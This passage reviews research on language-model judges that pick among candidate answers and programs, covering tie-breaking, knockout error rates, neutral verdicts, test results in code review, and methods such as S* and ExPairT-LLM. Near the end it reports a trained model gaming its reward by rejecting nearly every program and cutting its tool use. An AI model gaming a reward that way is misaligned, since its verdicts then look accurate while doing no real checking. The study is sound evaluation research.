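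A judge that produces fewer ties does not necessarily choose better. When Zhou and colleagues used a more detailed rubric that added a point for each criterion met, the Prometheus judges gave fewer candidates the top score, but their average performance did not improve relative to other judges.

Frequent ties can also be harmless. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) selects answers to cause-and-effect questions using a program that checks each answer against formal rules. The program's score has only seven possible values, so candidates often tie for the top. The researchers compared taking the first tied candidate with always taking the worst one. For seven of the eight sets of results, taking the worst lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points. The widest range for any set was 4.3 points, and that set's worst-case accuracy was still 34.1%, compared with 17.7% for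 majority voting.

The result probably differs from JETTS because candidates sharing the program's top score were usually all right or all wrong, while lenient judges gave the same score to right and wrong ones. The tie rate alone can't show this, but anyone with labelled test problems can calculate the minimum and maximum over the tied candidates. If the two are close, a better tie-breaking rule would make little difference.

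### How errors add up in a knockout

In a knockout, a tie has to be settled before the next round, and a bad decision can't be reversed. If only one of eight candidates is correct, it must win three matches to be chosen. If the judge is right in 80% of such matches and its errors are independent, the probability that it chooses the correct candidate is 0.8³, or 51%.

In the earlier example of 100 pairs, the judge was right on only 68% when a coin flip settled its contradictory verdicts. At that accuracy, the correct candidate's chance of winning the tournament falls to 0.68³, or 31%, which is still better than the 12.5% chance of picking it at random.

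The outlook improves if the pool has several correct candidates, because one can lose and another still win. Chen and colleagues derive how the chance of being correct changes from one round to the next. Let p be the chance that a candidate entering a round is correct, and q the judge's accuracy when a correct candidate meets a wrong one. Both candidates in a match are correct with probability p², and exactly one is correct with probability 2p(1 − p). The chance that the winner is correct is therefore

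p² + 2p(1 − p)q = p + (2q − 1)p(1 − p).

Applying this formula three times gives the result for eight candidates. The table compares a pool with exactly one correct candidate to a pool where each candidate has a 40% chance of being correct.

| Accuracy per match | One correct candidate | Each correct with 40% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (coin flip) | 12.5% | 40% |
| 68% | 31% | 66% |
| 80% | 51% | 82% |
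| 95% | 86% | 96% |

Guan and Du report that losing a strong candidate early was rarely a problem in their knockouts. That is plausible if most of their pools held several correct solutions or their judge was very accurate, but the finding may not hold for problems that a model almost never solves.

Asking the judge more than once per match can help, but a second call adds nothing if a coin flip settles split votes, as it does when the judge is asked in both orders. Three independent calls raise accuracy from 80% to 90%, and the lone correct candidate's chance of winning from 51% to 72%. That takes 21 calls instead of seven, and the gain disappears if the judge repeats its mistakes.

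In a league, unlike in a knockout, a single loss doesn't eliminate a candidate. In the version that Chen and colleagues describe, a win can count as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. JETTS also gives each candidate half a point when the judge's verdicts contradict each other in its round-robins. Half points, unlike a coin flip, don't give either candidate a win when the judge is unsure, and the other matches can still separate the two. A random choice is needed only if the final totals are equal.

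### Do judges admit that they can't decide?

A system can respond to ties only if it can detect them. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) studied whether judges use a neutral verdict when the instructions allow it. The judges were fact-checking rather than choosing among answers. They read a claim with evidence that human annotators had collected, and decided whether the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, was conflicting or was insufficient.

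One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a lack of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about people with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. The dataset's label was "conflicting", but a panel of three judges answered "refutes", with an average confidence of 96%.

The main test used 150 claims labelled "conflicting". The table shows how often four judges answered "supports" or "refutes" instead. The detailed prompt explained when to answer "conflicting", told judges not to reduce mixed evidence to one side, and gave three examples. The neutral prompt only described each verdict briefly.

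| Judge | Detailed prompt | Neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30% | 64% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48% | 63% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21% | 59% |

The judges often identified the conflict when asked about it separately. In a second call, Xu asked them whether the evidence contained both material support and material refutation, and required quotations for each. GPT-5.6 Terra found both in 29 of the 44 cases where it had taken a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45. The other two judges failed a check on whether this test worked for them. Asking separately may also lead a judge to identify a conflict that it did not take into account in its verdict.

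The panel's confidence was a poor indicator of error, averaging 90% when it wrongly took a side and 93% when it correctly did so. In 13 of 27 wrong decisions with complete votes, two judges had outvoted a third that gave a neutral verdict. Having the panel answer "conflicting" whenever any judge did reduced its error rate on these claims from 18.7% to 10.0%, but also reduced its accuracy on claims with one-sided evidence from 78% to 67%.

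Making judges list the evidence on each side before deciding had a similar drawback. It reduced GPT-5.6 Terra's rate of wrongly taking a side from 29% to 18%, but raised its rate of calling one-sided evidence conflicting from 9% to 20%.

All these rates depend on the dataset's labels, which may be unreliable. In a trial with 20 claims, one reviewer thought three should keep a "conflicting" verdict, and another thought two different ones should. Xu did not complete the full human review, so some of the judges' supposed errors may be reasonable readings of the evidence.

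The findings apply only partly to selection. Xu's task defines taking a side on a conflicting claim as an error. In selection, picking either of two correct candidates does no harm, and when only one is correct, the judge should take a side, because even a hesitant choice is useful if it is right more often than chance. In Landesberg's test, direct comparison was usually right when it broke a tie between scores, so a judge that answered "equal" more often could have made the selector worse.

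If a judge tends not to answer "equal", this matters more when a system uses that verdict to decide when to compare again, sample more or abstain. The judge may name a winner without detecting a clear difference, and the system would then skip the extra check. Zarei and colleagues added an "equal" option and found that the size of the problem also depends on the judge and prompt. A swap test can reveal some of the uncertainty that the verdict doesn't show.

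## Do test results help a judge decide which program is correct?

A system can run candidate programs and show the judge what happened, which it can't do with essays. Findings so far are mixed on whether this helps. In one study, two of six judges made no mistakes once they saw official test results. In three other studies, similar evidence changed the judges' verdicts little or not at all.

### Judging code by reading alone

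Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CodeJudgeBench*, tested 26 judges that read code without running it. The benchmark has 5,352 pairs of answers based on competition programming problems. Each pair contains one correct answer and one wrong one, written by strong models of the time such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. There are three tasks:

- In code generation, the judge chooses between two programs for the same problem.
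- In code repair, it reads a faulty program with its error message and chooses between two corrected versions.
- In test generation, it chooses between two unit tests, only one of which expects the right output.

A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests that came with the problem. The judges compared each pair in both orders and had to pick a winner. The table gives the average accuracy of seven judges. Random guessing would score 50%.

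| Judge | Reasoning model | Code generation | Code repair | Test generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 82% | 85% | 79% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Yes | 79% | 83% | 77% |
| QwQ-32B | Yes | 77% | 78% | 74% |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 71% | 72% | 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | 58% | 66% | 53% |
| Prometheus 14B | No | 59% | 63% | 49% |
| Self-Taught 70B | No | 57% | 60% | 52% |

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did much better than the others. For example, Qwen3-8B was more accurate than Self-Taught 70B, a model almost nine times its size that Meta trained for judging. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer judges would probably score higher.

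Moving the correct answer from one position to the other changed a judge's accuracy by up to 14 percentage points, and affected Gemini 2.5 Pro the least. Claude 3.7 Sonnet favoured the second position on all three tasks, while Qwen3-32B favoured the first for code generation and the second for code repair.

Scoring each program separately from 1 to 5 worked less well than judging both together, because about half the pairs tied. QwQ-32B gave the correct program the higher score in 46% of pairs, the lower score in 7%, and the same score in 47%. Breaking those ties at random would make it right 69% of the time, compared with 77% when it saw both programs together.

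Jiang and colleagues also ran a test similar to best-of-N selection, with five programs sampled from one model. The judge succeeded only if it preferred a correct program to every wrong one. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 82% of the time with programs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only 42% of the time with its own. All 17 judges did worse on Gemini's programs, so Gemini judging its own work doesn't fully explain the gap, and stronger coding models seem to make mistakes that are harder to detect.

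Judges also react to features that have no effect on what a program does. The published version of the benchmark paper, *CodeJudgeBench* (2026), reports that variable names and misleading comments can change a judge's verdict. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar biases, which persisted when the judges had to write test cases before scoring.

### Judges can be too strict or too lenient

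When a judge must pick one of two programs, its accuracy doesn't show whether it is too strict or too lenient. Judging programs one at a time separates false rejection (calling a correct program wrong) from false acceptance (calling a wrong program correct).

In *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared a judge's verdicts with the results of running tests. To label training data for a coding model, they divided programs into functions, had another model write tests for each function, and kept only the tests that a reference solution passed. GPT-5.4 mini then judged the same functions by reading them.

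The judge agreed with the tests on 73.2% of functions. It rejected 94.1% of the functions that failed their tests but accepted only 52.2% of those that passed.

Some of those rejections may have been right, because tests can miss bugs. When Nechnech and colleagues deliberately changed the behavior of reference functions, the tests caught 92.6% of the altered versions. If the tests caught the same share of the coding models' own mistakes, about 8% of the passing functions would be defective, which would not explain most of the judge's 48% rejection rate. Training on the judge's labels also produced a worse coding model than training on the test results.

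Judges of larger programs can make the opposite mistake. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied patches (changes to an existing program) written by AI coding agents. Many patches left out something the task required. When Llama 3.1 8B saw only the task and the patch, it accepted all nine such patches in a small development set. GPT-4.1 caught only 27% of defects.

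One patch was meant to make a feature of the Django web framework accept only True and False. The agent added a check that the value was in `(True, False)`, but Python treats 1 as equal to True, so the patched code still accepted 1. Llama 3.1 8B accepted the patch in all five votes when it had no other evidence, and rejected it in all five when given the failing test.

### Putting test results in the prompt

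Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, measured how test results affect models' judgments of short programs. The study repeats an experiment by Jin and Chen, who found that models reject more correct programs when they must also explain and fix the supposed errors.

Six models from six developers, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewed 1,036 Python and Java programs, of which 424 were labeled "correct" and 612 "buggy". Each model reviewed every program once without test results and once with the results of the examples in the written requirement. For each example, the prompt showed the value the program returned, the expected value and whether they matched. In each review, the model gave a verdict, an explanation and, if it rejected the program, a fix.

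Test results reduced false rejection by 1.5 percentage points from 16.0% (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 2.7 points) and false acceptance by 0.5 points from 0.8%. Both changes were clearly different from zero, but false rejection fell by much less than the five points Farrag had set in advance as large enough to matter in practice. After Farrag corrected the labels, false rejection fell by only 0.4 points, and the confidence interval included zero.

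On programs labelled correct, 96 rejections became acceptances and 57 acceptances became rejections. Many of these changes were probably random. The 96 new acceptances were about 24% of the original rejections, but reviewers also reversed 17% of such rejections when they happened to answer the same request twice.

The wording of the task affected reviewers' verdicts more than the test results did. Reviewers rejected 10.6% of the programs labelled correct when they only had to give a verdict and could not see the results, compared with 14.4% when they could see the results but also had to write an explanation and a fix.

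Farrag also tested two stronger models. The test results made no difference to false rejection for Qwen 3.7 Plus, but increased it by 2.4 points for Claude Opus 5.5. That increase was smaller and no longer clearly different from zero when the comparison included only answers obtained through the same interface.

Farrag cites two other studies that seem to contradict each other. Farrag reports that in *How Reliable Is LLM-as-Judge for Patch Correctness Assessment?* (2026), Zhan and colleagues told two judges that all tests had passed, and that this did not significantly affect their judgments. In the other study, Guo and colleagues found large improvements.

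The reviewers were older or smaller models than GPT-5.4, the agent that wrote the patches. In one condition, they saw notes on the patch, the task's requirements and possible omissions. A program had organized these notes, but nobody had checked them. In the other condition, the reviewers also saw whether the patch had passed the official tests. Each reviewer voted five times and could answer "uncertain". The table covers 122 patches, 90 defective and 32 acceptable.

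| Reviewer | Defective patches rejected, notes only | Defective patches rejected, with test results | Acceptable patches rejected, notes only | Acceptable patches rejected, with test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 98% | 75% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 69% | 96% | 66% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 43% | 91% | 44% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 51% | 100% | 41% | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 28% | 90% | 19% | 0% |
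| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 100% | 62% | 0% |

Five of the six reviewers improved on both measures, and GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1 judged every patch correctly. However, patches were counted as defective based on the same official tests. A reviewer that copied the test result would have scored 100%, so the experiment mainly measures whether reviewers follow decisive evidence. Guo and colleagues call the results an upper bound, because a system choosing a patch for a new task wouldn't have these tests.

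In *ProofPatch*, Che, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a related kind of evidence in mathematics. Lean is a language for writing theorems and proofs that a computer can check. Its checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. The researchers asked Qwen3.5-122B whether formal statements matched their ordinary-language versions.

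The judge assessed 84.5% of the statements correctly without help. The researchers then added evidence from the proof checker to its prompt, such as a counterexample to the statement or a sign that the statement's assumptions contradicted each other. Accuracy was practically unchanged, at 84.0%.

Test results may not improve a judge's verdict because the judge had already noticed the problem, the tests check too little, or the judge ignores or misreads the results. If the labels are wrong, test results may improve the verdict without improving the judge's score. These studies include examples of all four cases.

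### The judge may already know

The result in *ProofPatch* came about mostly because the proof checker's evidence was redundant. For 47 statements, that evidence included a counterexample or showed that the assumptions were contradictory, but the judge called 40 of them wrong even without seeing the evidence. Following the evidence every time would have changed only seven of the judge's 1,487 usable verdicts, or less than 0.5%.

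The proof checker also missed most of the errors, flagging only 5% to 8% of the formal statements that didn't match their ordinary-language versions. Most of the rest were true and consistent but expressed the wrong idea, which a computer can't detect from the formal statement alone.

Farrag's reviewers already caught nearly every buggy program without test results, wrongly accepting one at most 29 times in 3,672 reviews, so they had little room to improve. With the test results, 22 of those acceptances became rejections and 5 rejections became acceptances, which left about 12 wrong acceptances. The relative reduction is large, but it amounts to only about half a percentage point.

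Test results help a judge more when they catch problems the judge would miss, such as the omissions in Guo and colleagues' patches. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026), a study of AI code reviewers, cites earlier work that found that checkers that run code and checkers that only read it have complementary strengths and work best together.

### The tests may check too little

A failed test proves that a program is wrong, provided that the test itself is right. A passed test only rules out the errors that it covers. Suppose a fraction p of the candidates are correct, all correct candidates pass, and a fraction a of the wrong ones pass too. The probability that a program that passes is correct is then

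p / (p + (1 − p)a).

Suppose 40% of candidate programs are correct and every correct program passes the test. A program that passes then has an 87% chance of being correct if only a tenth of wrong programs also pass. That chance falls to 43% if nine tenths of wrong programs pass, which is close to the 40% before the test.

The examples in a written requirement are often closer to weak tests, because they exist to explain the task and usually cover a few ordinary inputs. Many of the errors that Farrag found in supposedly correct programs appeared only on other inputs, such as very large integers, negative or fractional numbers, text with unusual characters and lists with repeated values. A program with one of these errors could pass every example. The requirements for 18 of the tasks contained no runnable examples.

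Guo and colleagues measured how informative a single test was that a model wrote for the task. They used only tests that failed before the patch, since a test that already passed would not show whether the patch had fixed anything. If the patched program still failed the test, rejecting the patch was right 82% of the time. If it passed, accepting the patch was right only 30% of the time. About 30% of all submissions that changed any code were acceptable, so a pass may have provided almost no information. This comparison is rough because only some of the submissions had a usable test.

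Weak tests could also explain the result Zhan and colleagues report. If judges are told that every patch passed all its tests, that information can't help them distinguish good patches from bad ones. At most, it can make them more lenient towards all the patches.

### The judge may ignore or misread the results

Judges sometimes misread test results given in the prompt. Qwen2.5 72B rejected 47% of acceptable patches although the prompt showed that they had passed the official tests. Guo and colleagues examined 198 votes in which the model wrongly rejected a patch, and in 173 of them its explanation contradicted the evidence it cited. Typically, the model wrote that the tests had failed and then quoted the lines showing that they had passed.

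Clearer instructions didn't solve the problem. The researchers told the model to treat official test results as decisive and not to reject a patch because of vague warnings. It still wrongly rejected 40 of the 53 acceptable patches in the full set when the prompt didn't include those warnings, and 45 when it did.

The smaller Llama 3.1 8B usually followed the test results but misread some of them. It rejected one correct patch in all five votes, each time incorrectly reporting that tests had failed. The task description included a long account of the program's failure before the patch, and the model seems to have confused that failure with the new test result.

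It is harder to tell whether Farrag's reviewers ignored the test results. When a reviewer rejects a program that passes every example, the reviewer may have overlooked the results or found an error that the examples don't cover. Testing whether reviewers ignore results would require results that establish whether the program is correct, as Guo and colleagues' did.

### The labels may be wrong

Farrag first labelled the programs by running them on the strongest public tests available. Reviewers kept rejecting certain programs labelled correct, so Farrag searched for inputs on which those programs gave wrong answers, and found defects in 79 of the 424 programs. In 29 of the 39 newly discovered cases in one group, a reviewer had already named the defect.

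Many apparent false rejections were therefore justified. With corrected labels, the false rejection rate for reviews without test results fell from 16.0% to 5.9%.

The correction also shrinks the apparent benefit of the test results. With the original labels, test results led to 39 fewer rejections in 2,536 reviews of supposedly correct programs. With the defective programs removed, they led to only about 8 fewer in 2,062 reviews. About 31 of the 39 therefore involved defective programs. The original labels counted these as improvements, but the reviewers had switched from a right verdict to a wrong one, perhaps because the program passed the examples.

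Chance may explain part of this shift. Farrag searched for defects mainly in programs that reviewers had rejected without seeing test results. If reviewers judge such programs again, they will accept some of them by chance alone.

People also find it hard to judge whether code is correct. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework* (2025), developers independently judged whether patches were valid and agreed only weakly (Fleiss's kappa of 0.31, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed much more often when they worked from the same list of requirements for each fix.

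### Using the results as a rule

A system can apply a fixed rule to test results, such as rejecting every program that fails a test, instead of relying on a judge to interpret them. This removes the risk that the judge will misinterpret a result, but also prevents it from detecting that a test is wrong.

Che and colleagues had their system call a statement wrong whenever their proof checker found a counterexample or contradictory assumptions, whatever the judge had said. Accuracy with this rule was 84.7%, compared with 84.5% for the judge alone and 84.0% with evidence in the prompt. The rule changed seven verdicts and improved five of them. The other two statements were labelled as faithful, but both are false when n = 0, so the rule may have been right about those as well. With so few changes, the experiment can't show that a rule works better than a prompt.

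Farrag tested a more elaborate rule, which Jin and Chen had devised to reverse false rejections. When a reviewer rejects a program and proposes a fix, the system runs both versions. It overturns the rejection if they give the same output on every input it tries, or if the fixed version fails where the original succeeds.

On Python programs, the rule reduced the false rejection rate from 12.5% to 8.6%, measured against the original labels. Showing reviewers the test results had reduced it by only about 1.8 points on the same programs. But the rule also had more information, because it compared the two versions on extra inputs that a model had generated. Of the 62 rejections it overturned, 39 depended on that comparison and not on the tests. False acceptance rose from 0.8% to 1.2%. The rule can only overturn rejections, so it can't catch a bug that the reviewer missed.

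The rule looks much less useful once the labels are corrected. Of the 195 supposedly false rejections it was applied to, 137 were of programs that turned out to be defective. The rule overturned 32 of those 137 rejections and only 30 of the other 58, so more than half of the rejections it overturned were of defective programs.

A rule also depends on the tests working as intended. One of the original benchmarks contained tests that the released code never ran, so every program that loaded appeared to pass. When the tests didn't run, the rule turned 19 correct rejections of buggy programs into acceptances, compared with 11 when they ran properly.

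Guo and colleagues recommend automatically rejecting a patch when it causes a reliable test to fail, without asking the reviewer to read the result again. Passing a test wouldn't lead to automatic acceptance, and the reviewer would decide the cases the tests leave open. They didn't test this exact policy. The system they evaluated also accepted patches automatically when a single model-written test passed, and it rejected about two thirds of acceptable patches. Most of those wrong rejections came from the reviewer, an 8-billion-parameter model that decided the cases the tests hadn't settled.

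### What this means for choosing among several programs

Of these studies, only *CodeJudgeBench* had judges choose between programs, and those judges didn't see the candidates' test results. In the other studies, judges assessed one program or statement at a time, so the results apply only indirectly to best-of-N selection.

False acceptance and false rejection affect selection differently. If the judge rejects one correct program, the system can still return another, but if it accepts a wrong one, the system may return that instead of a correct program. Suppose a pool contains two correct programs and three wrong ones. The system picks at random among the programs the judge accepts, or among all five if it accepts none. The table compares two judges that are each right 73.2% of the time on an equal mix of correct and wrong programs, assuming their errors are independent.

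| Judge | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | System returns a correct program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, as in Nechnech and colleagues' comparison | 52.2% | 5.9% | 79% |
| Balanced | 73.2% | 26.8% | 68% |

The strict judge selects better here even though it rejects almost half of the correct programs. A small reduction in false acceptance can therefore improve selection more than a larger reduction in false rejection. The strict judge's main weakness is that it rejects all five programs about 19% of the time, and the choice is then random.

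Test results help a judge choose between programs only if the results differ between them. Suppose two of five programs are correct. If all five pass, the results give no reason to prefer any of them. If a reliable test eliminates two of the three wrong programs, a random choice among the remaining three is right two times in three, up from two in five.

Removing the programs that fail the test also makes the judge's task easier. Suppose the judge picks the correct program in 80% of matches between a correct and a wrong one. A knockout tournament with a random draw then returns a correct program 81% of the time when all five candidates enter, and 91% of the time when only the three that pass the test enter. In practice, the gain may be smaller, because the wrong program that passes the test may also be the one the judge is most likely to mistake for correct.

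A selector can discard programs that fail a reliable test and let the judge choose among the rest. If every candidate fails, either none is correct or the test is wrong, and the system needs another way to choose or new candidates. If several pass, only a test on which they behave differently can separate them, and the examples in the requirement may not include one.

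## Does it help if the judge chooses what to run?

When several programs pass every available test, a language model acting as judge can write a new input on which they behave differently. The system runs the programs on this input, and the judge chooses between the outputs. The gain over simpler selectors has ranged from zero to about 25 percentage points, and was largest when the judge was stronger than the model that wrote the programs.

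### The S* method

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) designed S*, an early method of this kind, for programming contests. In these contests, the problem statement includes a few public tests, and a program must also pass a larger hidden set to count as correct. In the CodeContests benchmark, for example, a problem has on average 2 public tests and 202 hidden ones.

S* generates 16 candidate programs and gives the model up to two chances to debug each one using the public tests. It then selects a program in five steps:

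1. The model reads the problem and writes a set of test inputs.
2. The system runs every candidate on these inputs and groups the candidates whose outputs are identical.
3. For each pair of groups, the system draws one program from each. The model sees both programs and writes inputs that should make them behave differently.
4. The system runs both programs on the new inputs. The model looks at the results and picks the better program, whose group gets one point.
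5. The system returns a random program from the group with the most points.

Grouping reduces the number of comparisons. If 16 programs fall into four groups, S* makes 6 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair of programs. A group's size doesn't affect its score, so a correct program can win even if most candidates share the same mistake.

Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list, or 0 if the list is empty. Program A does this correctly. Program B starts with 0 as its best value and replaces it whenever it finds a larger number, so it returns the wrong answer only when every number in the list is negative.

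| Input | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| [3, 7, 2] | 7 | 7 |
| [] | 0 | 0 |
| [−4, −1] | −1 | 0 |

If the model writes these three inputs in the first step, the last one puts A and B in different groups. The model then sees both programs and might write the input [−5], for which A returns −5 and B returns 0. A judge that sees these outputs only has to notice that 0 isn't in the list, while one that only reads the code has to notice B's starting value and work out when it matters.

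However, the method depends on the first set of inputs. If they didn't include a list of negative numbers, S* would put A and B in the same group. S* never compares programs within a group, so if that group won, it would choose between A and B at random.

### How much do the chosen inputs add?

Li and colleagues compared four ways of selecting among eight debugged programs per problem, using programming-contest problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. All four methods first discarded programs that failed the public tests. One then chose at random, one chose the program that passed the most model-written tests, one had a judge compare programs without running them, and the last used the S* procedure. The table shows how often each method returned a correct program.

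| Selection method | Programs by Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Programs by Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | Programs by GPT-4o mini | Programs by QwQ-32B-Preview | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public tests only | 42.3% | 54.6% | 54.1% | 64.3% | 53.8% |
| Model-written tests | 42.3% | 57.8% | 55.2% | 65.9% | 55.3% |
| Judge alone | 42.3% | 55.5% | 56.3% | 68.6% | 55.7% |
| Distinguishing inputs | 44.5% | 58.3% | 57.3% | 69.7% | 57.5% |

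Distinguishing inputs gave the best result for all four models, but the average gain over the judge alone was only 1.8 percentage points. The researchers ran each experiment once, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences.

Model-written tests helped a little, contrary to the paper's conclusion. The paper gives their average as 53.1%, which would make them slightly worse than public tests alone, but the four scores for that method average 55.3%.

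A better-known result from the same paper makes S* look much stronger, but it combines the effects of better candidates and better selection. With candidates from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, S* solved 85.7% of 511 LiveCodeBench problems, compared with 75.8% for majority voting on the programs' outputs. S* debugged its candidates before choosing, while the voting system used the original ones. The paper has no experiment that separates the effect of debugging from the effect of selection for this model.

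On CodeContests, S* with o1-mini had a correct candidate program for 58.2% of problems but returned a correct one for only 48.5%. Selection therefore failed on about one in six of the problems that had a correct candidate.

These scores are now mainly of historical interest. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5-nano, a small model, solves 88.5% of the same 511 problems without any selection.

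### Finding inputs without a judge

He and colleagues use differential testing, an older software engineering technique. Testers run several programs that should do the same thing and look for inputs on which they disagree. The researchers' system, DiffCodeGen, gets its inputs from a fuzzer, a tool that generates inputs automatically and keeps those that reach new parts of the code.

DiffCodeGen fuzzes one of 18 candidates for a minute, then runs all 18 on the inputs it has kept. The distance between two programs is the share of inputs on which they behave differently. It uses these distances to divide the programs into two clusters and returns the most central program of the larger one. This is close to majority voting, except that programs can count toward the same majority without behaving identically on every input. The method fails when most candidates are based on the same misunderstanding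 of the task.

The researchers compared DiffCodeGen with a version of S* that had no access to public tests. DiffCodeGen did better with all seven models. With GPT-4o mini, it solved 54.4% of problems in 22 minutes, while the S* version solved 47.7% in 9.9 hours. However, as He and colleagues describe it, that version gives both programs a point whenever their outputs match. In the original S*, a model looks at the outputs and picks a winner, so this comparison does not test the judge's contribution.

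A second experiment comes closer to testing this. The researchers gave GPT-4.1-mini the fuzzer's inputs and the candidates' outputs, then had it either score each program or compare programs in pairs, with each pair shown in both orders. The table shows the share of problems solved on a later version of LiveCodeBench, averaged over two runs.

| Model that wrote the programs | Clustering | Pointwise judge | Pairwise judge |
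|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 46.4% | 50.9% | 49.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 65.4% | 65.4% | 66.2% |
| GPT-5-nano | 86.6% | 86.5% | 85.3% |

The judge clearly helped only with programs by GPT-4.1-nano, a weaker model than the judge. Pairwise judging also used about 100 million tokens per run, while clustering used none. But a fuzzer generated the inputs, without regard to how easy their correct outputs were to work out. A judge might do better if it chose small inputs that made this easy.

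### Where choosing from outputs fails

*Semantic Voting* (2026) notes that if the inputs miss a boundary case, a wrong answer shared by many programs can look correct. With good inputs, three ways of combining the programs' outputs did about equally well in all 18 configurations tested, which suggests that finding good inputs is the harder part. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion and describes a model trained to search for good inputs. The model can run both programs on a proposed input, check that the input obeys the problem's rules, and try again. The check matters because a correct program may behave oddly on an input the rules exclude.

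Another problem is that the model has to predict the correct output to write an ordinary test, and its prediction may be wrong. In *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (2026), a study of programs for industrial controllers, a model writes the tests before any candidate, and the system hides them from the model while it writes the code. Even so, the same misunderstanding of the task can appear in both the tests and the programs. S* avoids the prediction because the model only chooses between outputs that the programs have produced. But a model that misunderstands the task can still choose the output that fits its misunderstanding.

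If a problem has only one correct output, at most one of two programs that disagree is right, and both may be wrong. When both are wrong, the judge still gives one of their groups a point. That point can change the result only if the correct group loses a match. Suppose there are one correct group and four wrong ones, and the judge picks the same wrong group in all four of its matches. That group gets four points and the correct group gets at most three, so S* returns a wrong program.

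Finally, the judge may misread the outputs, as Qwen2.5 72B misread test results in Guo and colleagues' study of patches. Better inputs don't prevent this, although short outputs may make it less likely.

### Checking the winning group again

*ExPairT-LLM* (Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen, 2026) addresses the case where different programs end up in the same group. The method also groups programs by output and holds a round-robin tournament between the groups. In each match, the judge sees the task, the inputs and two sets of outputs, but not the programs.

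The model then compares the first program in the winning group with each of the others. If it predicts that a pair will behave differently, it has to supply an input that shows the difference, and the system runs both programs on that input to check. A confirmed difference splits the group, and the tournament starts again with the new input. If the model finds no difference, the system returns the first program.

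In the researchers' example, the task is to return the length of a string. Given the input "Banana", two of the four programs return 6, one returns 5 and one returns 4. The judge correctly picks 6, but one of the two programs that returned 6 does so for every string. The model then proposes the input "Apple", for which that program still returns 6 and the other returns 5. The judge picks 5, which leaves only the correct program.

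If the pool contains a correct program and the model never makes a mistake, this method always returns a correct program. Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen also derive a minimum probability that the correct group wins when the model does make mistakes. For this they assume that:

- the model's errors are independent of each other;
- it picks the correct group more than half the time, whichever wrong group it faces;
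- its choice between two wrong groups is a coin toss.

The second assumption has some support. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, OpenAI's o1-mini chose the right outputs 87% of the time for programs by CodeLlama and 96% of the time for programs by DeepSeek-Coder. These are averages, though, so the judge could still regularly prefer one particular wrong output.

The argument for independence is weaker. The researchers point out that each question is a separate call, with no memory of the others. But a model that misunderstands the task in one call may misunderstand it in the next, and Kohli found correlated errors even between different models. The coin-toss assumption also excludes the possibility that a wrong output beats all the others, as in the example with five groups.

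The check within the winning group may also be unreliable. When one program was correct and the other wrong, o1-mini found an input that separated them 72% of the time for CodeLlama and 61% for DeepSeek-Coder. If a wrong program comes first in a group with three correct ones, three independent attempts at the 61% rate would all miss the difference only 6% of the time. But the attempts probably aren't independent, because the three correct programs should give the same outputs, and a model that overlooks an edge case once is likely to overlook it again.

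In the main experiments, o1-mini judged 25 programs per problem, all written by older models. When CodeLlama wrote the programs for HumanEval, the method chose a correct one on 89.1% of problems, compared with 62.5% for CodeT, which relies on model-written tests. These scores exclude problems on which all or none of the candidates were correct. The method needed about 26 model calls per problem on average.

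Both parts of the method improved accuracy. When the researchers picked the largest group instead of letting the judge choose between groups, accuracy on HumanEval fell by 24.6 percentage points. Leaving out the check within the winning group lowered it by 7.7 points.

The judge therefore seems far more useful here than in He and colleagues' experiment. One likely reason is that o1-mini was much stronger than the models that wrote the programs, and could often detect that most of them were wrong. When o1-mini judged its own programs, accuracy on LiveCodeBench rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. But the researchers compared the method only with using the first program the model wrote, so this test does not show whether the judge did better than choosing the largest group.

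### A judge that has to find a failing input

A judge can also look for an input on which a single program fails. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, trained a model called Arbiter to do this for contest problems. Arbiter reads the problem and one candidate, can write and run its own tests, and then gives a verdict. If it rejects the program, it also gives a diagnosis and, unless it suspects that the program won't compile, must supply a short script that generates a counterexample (a valid input on which the program fails).

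During training, a separate system checked each counterexample against the problem's rules and a reference solution. Correctly rejecting a program earned only 0.05 points out of 1, while a counterexample that this check confirmed had broken the program earned another 0.75.

The researchers chose this scheme because rewarding only correct verdicts had failed. Since 85% of the training programs were wrong, the model could score well by rejecting nearly all of them. Its tool calls fell from about five per program to fewer than one, and its accuracy on a separate set of programs stayed below 60%.

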